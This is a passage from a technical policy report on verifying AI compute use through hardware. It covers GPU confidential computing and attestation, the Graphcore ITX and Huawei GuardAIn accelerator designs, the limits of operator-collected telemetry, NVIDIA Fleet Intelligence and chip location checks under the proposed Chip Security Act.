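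However, the CPU will sign whatever the guest puts in that field. A dishonest guest on server A could fetch a report from B's GPU over the network and embed it, and the quote would still be valid. To rule this out, the verifier must know that the guest accepts a report only from the GPU with which it has opened an encrypted session, and that it sends its work through the same session. The GPU authenticates itself when the session opens, the guest holds the keys at the other end, and the quote identifies the guest. If any of these links is missing, the quote and the GPU report may both be valid but describe two unconnected machines.

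A service that checks a virtual machine's quote and a GPU's report together, as NVIDIA's does, confirms that each is valid. Showing that they belong together requires a link between them. Without one, a company with eight GPUs could submit the same GPU's report with the quotes of eight virtual machines, each running approved work, while the other seven GPUs did something else. The verifier can catch this by recording the unique identity in every GPU report, but it can't catch a false pairing in which each GPU appears only once.

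### What the 2025 security study found

The encrypted session is supposed to keep the hypervisor from reading or changing data passing between the guest and the GPU. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested that protection and first published their results in July 2025. They gave one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server, modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record the drivers' activity, and identified six routes by which data moves.

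| Route | Finding |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | The contents are encrypted, but the host can read data about the command queue and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The contents are encrypted, but timing could reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | The contents are encrypted; the host can see that a fault has occurred, which carries little risk |
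| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Some set-up data is exposed, though the GPU still checks signatures on the set-up commands |
| Erasure of GPU memory | The host can read the erasure commands and could alter the signals that report completion |
| CUDA, including user data, kernels and launch settings | Unknown, because NVIDIA's code is closed |

These are mostly weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. Gu and colleagues did not build a complete attack on a customer's workload, and none of the weaknesses exposes the key that signs the GPU's report. The researchers disclosed the findings to NVIDIA and recommended that it encrypt the exposed data as well.

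The leaks would concern a cloud customer, but a verifier has more reason to worry that the host might drop or repeat commands, because even an honest guest's log could then differ from what the GPU did. However, these commands manage the GPU's resources and do not launch kernels, so the study does not show that a hypervisor could skip a training step unnoticed. Kernel launches take the CUDA route, which the researchers could not inspect. They saw the CUDA software fetch encryption keys and inferred that it uses them to protect kernels and launch settings, but they call this "reasoned speculation". The CUDA route matters most to a record of compute use, and the public evidence that it is protected therefore still consists of NVIDIA's own statements.

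### One server or many?

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list one GPU per virtual machine in confidential mode for both Hopper and Blackwell (NVIDIA, 2025). They also list a separate mode, Protected PCIe, which gives a single virtual machine eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but, to preserve speed, not traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. Older descriptions say that confidential mode works with only one GPU at a time, which was true of the first software releases and still true of the server on which Gu and colleagues ran their tests.

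The restriction no longer holds for Blackwell, where confidential training now works on several GPUs within one server. NVIDIA now describes confidential computing on up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with encrypted NVLink, and a June 2026 paper by Asad and Grunseid describes running and training models on eight B200s in that configuration.

Much less is known about training across many servers. In an ordinary cluster, network cards read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this. Data must go from the GPU to its own CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. At each end it passes through the bounce buffers, where Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Confidential virtual machines can still form a cluster if software encrypts the traffic between them, as *C8s* does. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how fast such a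 cluster would train a model, and it can't be determined from their results for one server.

A newer standard, TDISP, would let the CPU give a GPU or network card direct access to the virtual machine's protected memory, so the bounce buffers would be unnecessary. Nertney and Mandakolathur present it as one of two ways to connect Hopper and Blackwell GPUs to a CPU's TEE. But Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's notes for version 590 of its driver still listed only bounce buffers for both generations. Linux received its first support for the link encryption TDISP relies on in February 2026, and the June benchmark still describes TDISP as a future direction.

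NVIDIA's next generation extends the protected area from a server to a rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. But a training run on 10,000 GPUs would still need 139 such racks, or 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each. The verifier would have to bind together the attestation reports within each rack or server, then establish that all the racks or servers were working on the declared job.

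### What does confidential mode cost?

Performance affects whether developers would accept confidential mode as a condition of verification. Asad and Grunseid measured confidential mode's effect on performance using a server with two Intel CPUs and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice on the same disks, model and GPUs, changing only the GPU's confidential setting and the type of virtual machine. They restarted the server between runs because an early test without a restart had shown a 16% performance loss for a workload whose true loss was 2%.

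| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% of throughput |
| Running a model on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% of throughput |
| Running a model on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% of throughput |
| Running a model on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% of throughput |
| Training on eight GPUs, mixture-of-experts model | 11% more time per step |
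| Training on eight GPUs, dense model, 16-bit numbers | 13% more time per step |
| Training on eight GPUs, dense model, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each piece of text, while a dense model uses all of it.)

Most of the slowdown from confidential mode on a single GPU comes from sending it commands. Each submission takes about 3.5 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because it must then cross the encrypted channel. One language model required about 185 submissions for each step of its output, so confidential mode added roughly 2.3 milliseconds per step, raising the time from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by combining many kernels into one submission. In a synthetic test, combining them all reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

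Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced NVLink bandwidth by 10% to 18%, and tuning doesn't remove this overhead. Arithmetic runs at almost full speed, but training slows the most because the GPUs constantly exchange results.

The low figures agree reasonably well with NVIDIA's. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, and its table for eight-GPU B300 hardware shows losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number and length of simultaneous requests. Both sources have an interest in the results, since NVIDIA sells the GPUs and Asad and Grunseid work for a company named after the technology. Asad and Grunseid's paired design is sound, but they tested only one server, assumed the system was secure and left out the time needed for attestation and start-up.

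If the 13% figure held for a whole cluster, a 90-day training run would take about 102 days. A developer might accept that in exchange for permission to train. The gap between tuned and unmodified software creates a different problem, because a prover could blame poor configuration for a third of its missing capacity and use that capacity for undeclared work. The verifier could check that explanation by running the declared software on the same hardware and measuring the loss.

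### Physical access and the record of flaws

The threat model in Gu and colleagues excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package to probe its memory. In October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), researchers with physical access to servers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. A prover with such an attestation key could sign a quote for software that never ran and attach a GPU report of its choice. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that both vendors consider such attacks out of scope and that AMD plans no firmware updates. This leaves a verifier exposed when the prover owns the data center. Checking the version number in the quote wouldn't be enough, because some of the attestation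 keys came from machines that were up to date.

Attackers have also found ways in through software. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four in Intel's TDX, published between 2022 and 2026. The number of studies is a poor guide to how easily a prover could exploit the flaws. Vendors can fix many of them with updates, which a verifier can require. But if researchers disclose a flaw in June, the quotes a prover has submitted since January become less convincing, and nobody can go back and collect them again on a repaired machine.

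Baker and colleagues conclude that security features built into AI chips could offer the clearest view of how the chips are used, but face severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side distrusts. They want published, thoroughly vetted hardware designs dedicated to secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, and say that both the designs and their adoption in leading chips remain unfinished. NVIDIA's current design is far from open, and Gu and colleagues could not determine exactly which of the GPU's internal processors sets up confidential mode, even after studying NVIDIA's drivers and patents.

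Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the right standard for verification is hardware that reveals tampering, comparable to what nuclear inspectors rely on. A verification regime might therefore not need hardware that nobody can break. Attestation alone doesn't meet this standard once a prover has extracted a CPU's key, because a remote verifier can't tell a forged quote from a genuine one. Signs of tampering would then have to come from the server itself, through seals, cameras or an inspector who opens the case.

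## Can an accelerator be secured without trusting its host at all?

NVIDIA's confidential mode leaves a virtual machine running the customer's own software in control of the GPU. A few research designs instead place the trust boundary at the edge of the accelerator, so the server's CPU, operating system and driver only carry encrypted data that they can't read, or change without being detected. If that works, a verifier doesn't have to examine the prover's host software to know what program a chip loaded.

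### Graphcore's ITX

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes ITX, a set of experimental extensions that Microsoft and Graphcore built into Graphcore's GC200 chip, which Graphcore calls an Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). The chip has 1,472 cores, each with its own on-chip memory. The threat model assumes that an attacker controls the hypervisor and host operating system and has physical access to the server. It also assumes that the chip's package, its designers and the authority that issues its certificates can be trusted.

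The root of trust is a separate chip on the same board, the Confidential Compute Unit. When it first starts, it generates a random secret that never leaves it, so even the manufacturer doesn't know the secret. It derives its attestation key from this secret and the hashes of its firmware, and changed firmware therefore ends up with a different key. A training job then runs as follows:

1. The developer compiles the training program on a trusted machine elsewhere and encrypts it. The compiler also writes a manifest, which contains the program's hash and a schedule of the decryption keys it will need. Whoever supplies the training data encrypts it with a separate key.
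2. The host asks the Confidential Compute Unit to prepare a protected job. The unit switches the IPU into trusted mode, wipes its memory and measures its configuration. The host can no longer reach the chip's memory or configuration registers. Only a reset ends this mode, and the chip's memory is wiped again before the host regains access.
3. The unit signs a report covering the configuration, the manifest and the certificates of everyone taking part.
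4. The participants check the report and send their keys to the unit through the host, which can't open them.
5. The IPU fetches the program and data from the host's memory in blocks of up to one kilobyte. Encryption engines at the edge of the chip decrypt each block and check that nobody has altered it. Saved checkpoints and the finished model leave the chip encrypted.

This works partly because an IPU's encrypted program already contains the whole sequence of work. Graphcore's compiler decides in advance what every core will do, where it will keep its data and when it will communicate. A GPU's host, by contrast, launches one kernel after another and so controls the work throughout.

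The compiler must number every encrypted block and never use a number twice with the same key, because reuse would break the encryption. Code on the chip compares the numbers with those it expects, so it can detect if the host repeats or swaps blocks. Each encryption engine can hold only 16 keys, so the compiler may also have to schedule pauses for changing them. The runtime, the part of Graphcore's software that stays on the host, delivers the blocks and requests the new keys at each pause. If it departs from the schedule, decryption fails. A dishonest host can therefore stop the job, but it can't make the chip train a different model.

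The compiler remains in the TCB because a faulty one could turn a harmless script into a different program. Vaswani and colleagues suggest that participants who distrust one another each review the script, compile it independently and confirm that the manifests match.

In tests of ITX on three image classifiers, protection added 58% to the training time of the smallest and 3% to that of the largest, which took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089. The throughput figures show that the delay was about 34 seconds in both cases, because nearly all of it came from setting up and closing the protected job. Encrypting data during training accounted for 4% of the overhead.

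The tests used a development board running one IPU at reduced speed. The prototype couldn't resume an interrupted job securely, and it omitted the final check of the decrypted program's hash against the manifest. It also didn't encrypt the connections between IPUs or between the IPU and its root of trust. Someone with physical access, such as a prover that owns the board, could exploit the connection to the root of trust to obtain the job's keys. Vaswani and colleagues say that a later chip could fix this by containing the root of trust.

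### Huawei's Ascend-CC and GuardAIn

Graphcore designed new circuits for ITX. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) tried to get similar protection from an existing chip, Huawei's Ascend 910A, by changing only its firmware and supporting software. The 910A is a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator specialised for neural networks. It has 32 cores for that work, four general-purpose cores that can encrypt data, and a control processor that runs its firmware. The team, from Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, later developed the design into GuardAIn.

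In *GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues), the root of trust is a key that Huawei fixes in the NPU's fuses during manufacture. As the NPU starts, its control processor checks that Huawei signed the firmware, and measured boot records which version is running. A security module on the chip derives new keys for each session from the root key and the firmware measurement.

The design assumes that the model and the data belong to different parties. Each party uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on a secret key with the NPU. This method creates a shared secret over a channel that others can read, so the host can carry the messages without learning the keys. During the exchange, the NPU sends a signed statement of its firmware version, so a party can refuse to continue if the firmware is outdated or altered.

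The host then copies the encrypted model and data into the NPU's memory and tells the NPU to start. Before decrypting anything, the NPU's task scheduler cuts off the host's access to that memory and waits for confirmation. The NPU encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. It also refuses any request to write results over memory already in use, since a malicious host could otherwise use the output area to extract the model.

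However, the host still writes the list of tasks for the NPU. Each task points to the memory address of a small program, such as one for matrix multiplication. A malicious host could add, drop or reorder tasks, or redirect one to a different program. GuardAIn detects this with message authentication codes, which are short tags that only someone holding the right key can compute. For a model with three programs, whose individual tags are *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub>, the data owner computes two tags:

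*P*<sub>1</sub> = MAC<sub>D</sub>(addresses of the three programs)

*P*<sub>2</sub> = MAC<sub>D</sub>( MAC<sub>M</sub>( *b*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *b*<sub>2</sub> ‖ *b*<sub>3</sub> ) )

MAC<sub>D</sub> uses the data owner's key, and MAC<sub>M</sub> uses the model owner's. The model owner supplies the inner tag, and the host supplies the addresses after loading the model. Once the memory is locked, the scheduler recomputes *P*<sub>1</sub> from the addresses actually in the task list and aborts if the result differs. The NPU then decrypts each program, checks its tag and uses *P*<sub>2</sub> to confirm the order. For training, the model owner compiles the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update into one sequence, which the NPU checks in the same way.

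| Workload | Time added by GuardAIn |
|---|---|
| Loading a 125-million-parameter language model | 50–71% (about 0.17 seconds) |
| Running that model on 50 tokens of input | 16% |
| Running that model on 2,000 tokens of input | 0.91% |
| Running Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters | Generally under 0.1% |
| Training a 162-million-parameter language model | 0.16% |
| Training an image classifier (ResNet-152) | About 0.0003% |

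(A token is a word or part of a word.)

These figures are for one NPU working for one customer. Large training runs split a model across many chips, which would have to encrypt the results they exchange. The link between 910A chips carries 60 gigabytes per second, but GuardAIn's encryption peaked at 6.1. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that most ways of spreading one model over several NPUs would require dedicated encryption hardware. So GuardAIn needs no new circuits only at a scale far below the training runs that a treaty would cover. Its security analysis is also informal and excludes side channels, meaning leaks through timing or power use.

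### How unusual are these designs?

Most designs for securing accelerators still start with a TEE on the CPU. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, examined 51 designs for extending TEEs to accelerators and found that 42 rely on a CPU TEE. It classifies 16 designs as putting most of the control logic on the CPU, 31 as putting it on the accelerator or on hardware attached to it, and four as dividing it between the two.

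Of the nine designs that need no CPU TEE, Wang and colleagues list five as using simulated accelerators. A sixth protects standard GPUs with a separate controller in the server, and a seventh uses reprogrammable chips. The other two, ITX and GuardAIn, are built on purpose-made AI chips.

| | ITX | GuardAIn | NVIDIA's confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's CPU that must be trusted | None | None | The whole confidential virtual machine, including the driver |
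| How the accelerator identifies the job | Signed hash of the manifest | Tags on the programs and their order | It doesn't |
| Changes to the accelerator | Encryption engines and a new root of trust | Firmware only | Built into the chip |
| Largest training test or supported size | One IPU | One NPU | Eight GPUs in a server |
| Status | Development board | Research prototype | On sale |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a CPU TEE isn't essential, because a driver can allocate memory and schedule work without seeing the contents. Excluding the driver also shrinks the TCB, though some of the trusted code moves to the accelerator. GuardAIn's TCB excludes the host's operating system but includes a minimal Linux kernel on the NPU, along with the task scheduler, memory manager and encryption code. The chip's manufacturer signs all of this code, so a verifier would have to examine the manufacturer's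 software instead of the prover's.

Compatibility is a bigger obstacle to a common verification scheme. Of the 51 designs, 40 support only one CPU architecture and 43 support only one type of accelerator. Only 12 have public source code. ITX and GuardAIn work with any CPU, but each depends on the internal structure of one company's chip. An agreement covering several vendors would need a separate design and security review for each vendor.

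Wang and colleagues also report that 34 of the 44 accelerators used in these studies have no attestation at all. That count includes gaming cards more than ten years old, so it describes researchers' test equipment better than today's data centres. They name Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA as the only vendors with complete attestation on an accelerator, but for Huawei and Graphcore they cite the two prototypes. Only NVIDIA's is a commercial product, and it depends on the CPU.

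### What would a verifier gain?

An ITX report contains much more information about a job than an NVIDIA report does. Suppose a company declares that it will train a weather model on ITX chips and gives the verifier its source code. The verifier compiles the code and compares the resulting manifest with the one in the signed report. If they match, the chip was set up to run that program, even though the company owns the host. The verifier can also work out how many FLOP each training step needs, because the program fixes the operations in advance.

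For the data, the report records only which participant supplies each stream and contains no hash of the contents, because Vaswani and colleagues trust every participant to supply its own data honestly. In verifying compute use, that participant is the prover. The same program could train a language model on general text or on material about weapons, and the manifest would be identical.

GuardAIn's tags are harder for an outsider to use. They show that the holders of two keys approved a sequence of programs, but the design needs only one key if the model and data have the same owner. A company that owns both could then approve any programs it liked. Giving the data owner's key to the verifier wouldn't solve this, because the verifier would receive a tag made with the model owner's key and couldn't tell which programs it represented. To check that, the verifier would also need the company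 to disclose the programs and the model owner's key.

Both designs stop a dishonest host from altering a customer's job, but a prover who is also the customer can still submit a forbidden one.

A verifier could get more control over an ITX job by joining as a participant. The key that decrypts the finished model depends on random numbers from every participant, so the company couldn't use the model without the verifier's contribution. Vaswani and colleagues designed this feature for companies that pool their data and don't propose it for inspections. However, the company decides who participates, so it could run the weather model with the verifier and a second model without it.

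It could also leave trusted mode, since ITX makes the mode optional. Suppose the company trains the weather model in trusted mode every day, resets the chips at six in the evening and trains a forbidden model in ordinary mode until morning. Every report the verifier receives would be genuine, but the overnight training would produce no report, so the verifier would need some other way to detect it.

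### Chips that run only in protected mode

One remedy is to build chips without an ordinary mode. Such a chip would refuse any program it hadn't first measured, so the company in the example could no longer run unrecorded jobs at night. Encryption alone would hide all the company's work from the verifier, so the chip would also have to sign a record of every job and number the records with a counter that can't go backwards. If the counter stood at 412 and the company produced 411 records, the verifier would know that one was missing. ITX has nothing equivalent. It lacks the protected long-term storage needed even to guarantee that a job resumes from its latest checkpoint.

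A stricter version would also control which jobs may run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a high-performance chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The report presents licensing as an option when the risks from AI justify it or when governments are dealing with less trusted actors.

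Compulsory protection would add relatively little time to a long job on one chip. The 34 seconds ITX adds would be negligible in a three-month training run, but would lengthen a one-minute test by more than half, and researchers run many short tests. Large clusters would slow down more because their chips constantly exchange results. Asad and Grunseid's measurements on eight NVIDIA GPUs, where training steps took 11% to 24% longer, are a better guide to that slowdown than either prototype. The rule would also apply only to new chips, and a prover could keep using its old ones. O'Gara and colleagues list the lead time before large-scale use among the open problems.

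Developers would object that research often requires them to change a program between steps, whereas ITX's strongest mode requires them to compile the whole job beforehand. Dhar and colleagues call ITX impractical for large real-world models partly for this reason. GuardAIn runs ordinary programs written in PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, but it too needs the training sequence fixed in advance.

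ITX could recover some flexibility by moving the compiler into a TEE on the host's CPU, but this would put host software back in the TCB. A regulator could instead exempt short jobs from the requirement to run a fixed program, since the largest training runs repeat much the same step for weeks and would be least restricted by it. But a prover might then split a forbidden run into thousands of short jobs, each continuing from the last one's checkpoint. The exemption would be safe only if the chip still recorded the short jobs and limited their total work.

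Debugging raises a similar conflict. GuardAIn blocks tools that inspect the NPU's memory or profile its performance, because a malicious host could use them to steal the model. Engineers need such tools to find faults, which are frequent in clusters of thousands of chips. In verification, though, the owner is usually debugging its own model, so this risk of theft does not apply. A chip designed for inspections could let the owner read the job's memory while blocking any change to the program, and note in the job's record that debugging was on. The designers would still have to prevent the owner from reading the chip's own keys, so this new interface would need its own security review.

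The hardest objection to answer is that if a chip accepts only the manufacturer's firmware and has no other mode, the manufacturer keeps lasting control over equipment it has sold. O'Gara and colleagues see a possible benefit in letting chip companies enforce their terms of service, for instance against customers who build AI clusters from cheaper gaming GPUs. A buyer might see that as a reason to choose another supplier. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that governments could use such mechanisms to increase surveillance or suppress legitimate activity, and they call for limits on who may see the information and act on it.

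Good design can reduce this power. An ITX chip creates its own secret, so the manufacturer has no copy to lose or hand over. But the manufacturer still signs the firmware, and Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that in their prototype, a malicious version of one firmware component could impersonate another version. Their main defence is that the chip runs only what the manufacturer has signed, which doesn't help a verifier who suspects the manufacturer. They also outline a stronger start-up procedure, which they left out of the prototype to keep its first-stage code simple.

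Baker and colleagues hope verification would allow narrower export controls, and buyers might accept the restrictions in return. O'Gara and colleagues see the same possibility, but add that governments might need extremely high confidence in the monitoring before relaxing existing controls, and would probably still want other defences. The chips would have to resist tampering by their owners, possibly including states, and the researchers regard that as unsolved.

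## What do usage reports collected by the operator's software prove?

Chips that run only in a protected mode are still a proposal, so a verifier that wants usage figures has to take them from existing accelerators. An NVIDIA data centre GPU can already report how long its tensor cores (the circuits that multiply matrices) were busy, how much data passed through its memory and its links to other chips, and how much electricity it drew. Operators collect these readings, called telemetry, to find faults and idle machines. If a verifier has reason to believe the readings, it could also use them to check whether a chip was as busy as the operator's declaration implies.

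### From the counter to the verifier

Suppose a GPU's tensor cores were busy for 80% of the past minute. NVIDIA's *Architecture*, part of the documentation for its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service, traces this figure's route. The driver gets it from the GPU. A library called NVML reads it from the driver, and a background program called DCGM reads it from NVML. A monitoring agent, which usually runs on the same server, collects it from DCGM. NVIDIA's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026) says the agent stores its readings in a local database and exports them from there to a remote service. A verifier would see the figure only after these steps, on a dashboard or in a report.

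The operator administers every program between the chip and the internet, which gives it several opportunities to interfere.

| Stage | Who controls it | What the operator could do to the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Counter on the chip | The chip's hardware | Possibly reset or overwrite it, if the GPU's mode lets an administrator write to the relevant register |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA, which signs it | Nothing, unless the firmware has a flaw |
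| Driver | The operator | Alter, withhold or replay it |
| NVML and DCGM | The operator | Alter, withhold or replay it |
| Agent and local database | The operator | Alter, withhold or replay it, or decide not to collect it |
| Connection to the service | The operator, until the data leave its network | Withhold or delay it |
| Monitoring service | NVIDIA | Nothing, but the service can only work with what it has received |

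An operator could alter a reading, for example from 80% to 5%. It could also withhold the reading and blame the gap on a crashed program, or replay last night's readings from a declared job while running an undeclared one. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, add that the operator's software could fabricate readings. They conclude that no improvement to the verifier's statistical analysis will expose an operator who can do this and will accept some loss of performance.

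Encrypting usage reports in transit does little to prove that they are accurate. The Fleet Intelligence agent connects to NVIDIA over HTTPS, which stops outsiders from reading or changing the data on the way. The agent identifies itself with a token that it receives when the customer enrols the machine. Because the token is stored on the operator's server, it shows only that the data came from someone with access to an enrolled machine.

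It is less clear whether the counter itself is safe from tampering. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) state in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a host with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. They offer this as background to their own measurements, and it goes further than Gu and colleagues' study of the H100 established. A verifier who already doubts the driver gains little from knowing whether the counter is safe.

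Even if the 80% reading is true, it is a share of time, and converting it into FLOP requires knowing which number format the chip was using. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Running totals are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that they can restart. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* defines the GPU's total energy consumption as the energy used since the driver was last reloaded. Reloading the driver is ordinary maintenance, but it restarts the total, so a verifier would need the last value before every reload to know how much energy the chip used in a month.

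### Which Fleet Intelligence fields does the GPU sign?

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence combines attestation and telemetry read by the host in one product. NVIDIA introduced it in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers install themselves, and described the telemetry as "customer managed and customizable". It became generally available in May 2026, free of charge.

By default, the agent runs an integrity check once a day. It sends the GPU's signed measurements to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail, according to NVIDIA's announcement of the general release. The usage readings are sent separately, and NVIDIA's documentation describes a device signature for the measurements but not for these readings.

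| Information | Does the GPU sign it? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Certificates for the chip's own key |
| Its firmware and configuration match the reference values | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Measurements taken by the chip |
| Serial number, driver version and VBIOS version in the inventory | No | The agent |
| Host name, operating system and IP addresses | No | The agent |
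| Utilisation, tensor-core activity, memory use, power and energy | No | DCGM, through the agent |
| Compute zone (where the machine is) | No | A label that the operator enters |

(The GPU's attestation report has its own fields for the device's identity and firmware versions. The inventory entries are separate copies that the agent reads from the host.)

Suppose a dashboard shows that a GPU passed its integrity check this morning and has averaged 3% utilisation since then. The GPU signed the evidence for the integrity check, but the 3% is the operator's own figure. A reader might trust the utilisation figure because of the integrity check.

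The operator also decides how much to send. NVIDIA's *Configuration* lists settings that leave the metrics out of the exported data, turn off attestation, or change how often the agent takes readings, from once a second to once a day. The operator supplies the address of the DCGM program that the agent reads from. In the documentation's examples, the operator switches off the profiling component, which from its name appears to supply the readings of tensor-core activity. None of this is suspicious in a tool for finding faulty hardware, because the operator would only be deceiving itself. A regulator relying on the tool would have to fix these settings in advance and find a way to check them.

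NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so customers can see what the agent collects, but a verifier can't tell from the code which program is running on the server. *Data Collection Rationale* says that the agent's version number "validates that the correct version of the agent is running", but the agent reports that number itself, and a modified copy could report the same number.

Attestation also covers only part of the fleet. Hopper GPUs can use Fleet Intelligence without it, so their reports depend entirely on trusting the host. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* states that the attestation applies to systems that are not in confidential mode. The GPUs that pass the integrity check are therefore running in the mode that, judging by evidence from the H100, gives the host the most access to the chip.

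Since version 1.5, customers have also been able to request a digitally signed PDF of their inventory report, according to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*. NVIDIA signs the PDF with its own certificate, not the GPU's key. The signature would stop an operator from editing the PDF before handing it to an auditor. But if the agent had supplied a false serial number, NVIDIA would have signed a report containing it.

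### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI hardware. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the purpose is to verify which chips they have, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, and that it would also check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it gave no start date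 and didn't explain how the location check would work.

These audits look for smuggled chips and don't check what the chips compute. Attestation helps with part of that task, because a neocloud that has sold a Blackwell GPU can't produce fresh signatures from it unless the new owner cooperates. But the signatures don't show where the GPU is. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines a compute zone as a group of machines in similar locations, such as a data centre, state or country. Customers originally assigned machines to zones in the service's web interface. NVIDIA's *Inventory* says that the agent now sends the zone to the service, but NVIDIA's *Usage* shows that the agent has only the name someone typed in when enrolling the machine. A company could move a rack abroad without changing the name, and every GPU in the rack would still pass its integrity check.

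A better location check measures how long the chip takes to reply. In December 2025, TRT World reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated a feature that estimates a chip's position from communication delays with servers that NVIDIA runs. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the general method, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

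The host also carries the messages in a location check, but it can delay the chip's reply and can't speed it up. A late reply makes the chip seem farther away than it is, while an operator trying to hide a smuggled chip wants it to seem nearer. As long as the chip's key stays secret and the host can't predict the message, the verifier can accept the upper limit on distance without trusting the host. A utilisation reading has no such physical limit, so the host can raise or lower it to suit the operator.

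The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement in the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and other members of both parties introduced a corresponding bill in the House. It was still a bill in mid-November 2026, when Infobae reported that the Senate was considering adding it and two other chip-security measures to the annual defence bill. The text accepts facility inspections, sworn statements from companies, or signals that the chips send when they connect. A sworn statement relies entirely on the operator's word, whereas a timed reply from the chip limits what the operator can plausibly claim.

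When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said the necessary technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, disagrees. In July 2025 it joined other industry bodies in asking Congress to reconsider "burdensome" tracking requirements and to commission a feasibility review first. In March 2026 it opposed the bill again, calling the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable.

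NVIDIA has not endorsed the bill. *Transformer* attributes this to a fear that overseas customers would stop trusting its chips, and NVIDIA insists that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA representatives had privately agreed that the company could meet the requirements but had never put this in writing. His account is weak evidence of the company's position because he supports the bill and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment about what he said. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad is firmer evidence that it considers some form of remote checking practical.

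The bill would help the government locate chips, but not disable those found where they shouldn't be. Foster says he will propose a stricter law next year requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Neither measure alone would make a utilisation figure more trustworthy.

### What would signing the reading on the chip add?

Usage reports would be more trustworthy if the GPU signed its usage readings as well as its firmware measurements. Each signed record would have to contain the reading, the device's identity and the verifier's nonce. The host could still relay the record, but it could no longer change a reading from 80% to 5% without invalidating the signature. The nonce would prevent the host from resending an old record, and the identity would prevent it from presenting an idle GPU's reading as that of a busy one.

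A signature doesn't stop the host from withholding a record. If each record gives the average utilisation for one minute, the operator can withhold the records for incriminating minutes. A running total that never goes down is harder to evade. Suppose a chip's total is 4.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP on 1 March and 5.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> on 1 April. Even without any records in between, the verifier knows that the chip performed 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in March, about 45% of an H100's theoretical maximum with 16-bit numbers. An operator that declared only 0.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> would have to explain the other 0.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

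The total has to survive restarts and driver reloads, which today's energy reading does not. The host must also be unable to write to the counter, because otherwise the GPU would sign whatever number the host put there. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore call for research on tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters as well as on attested telemetry. The verifier would then rely on the chip's hardware and the manufacturer's firmware, and could leave the driver, DCGM and the agent out of the TCB for this one claim.

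That would be a large gain, but only for the total. The verifier would still need the host's records to learn which model the operations were for.

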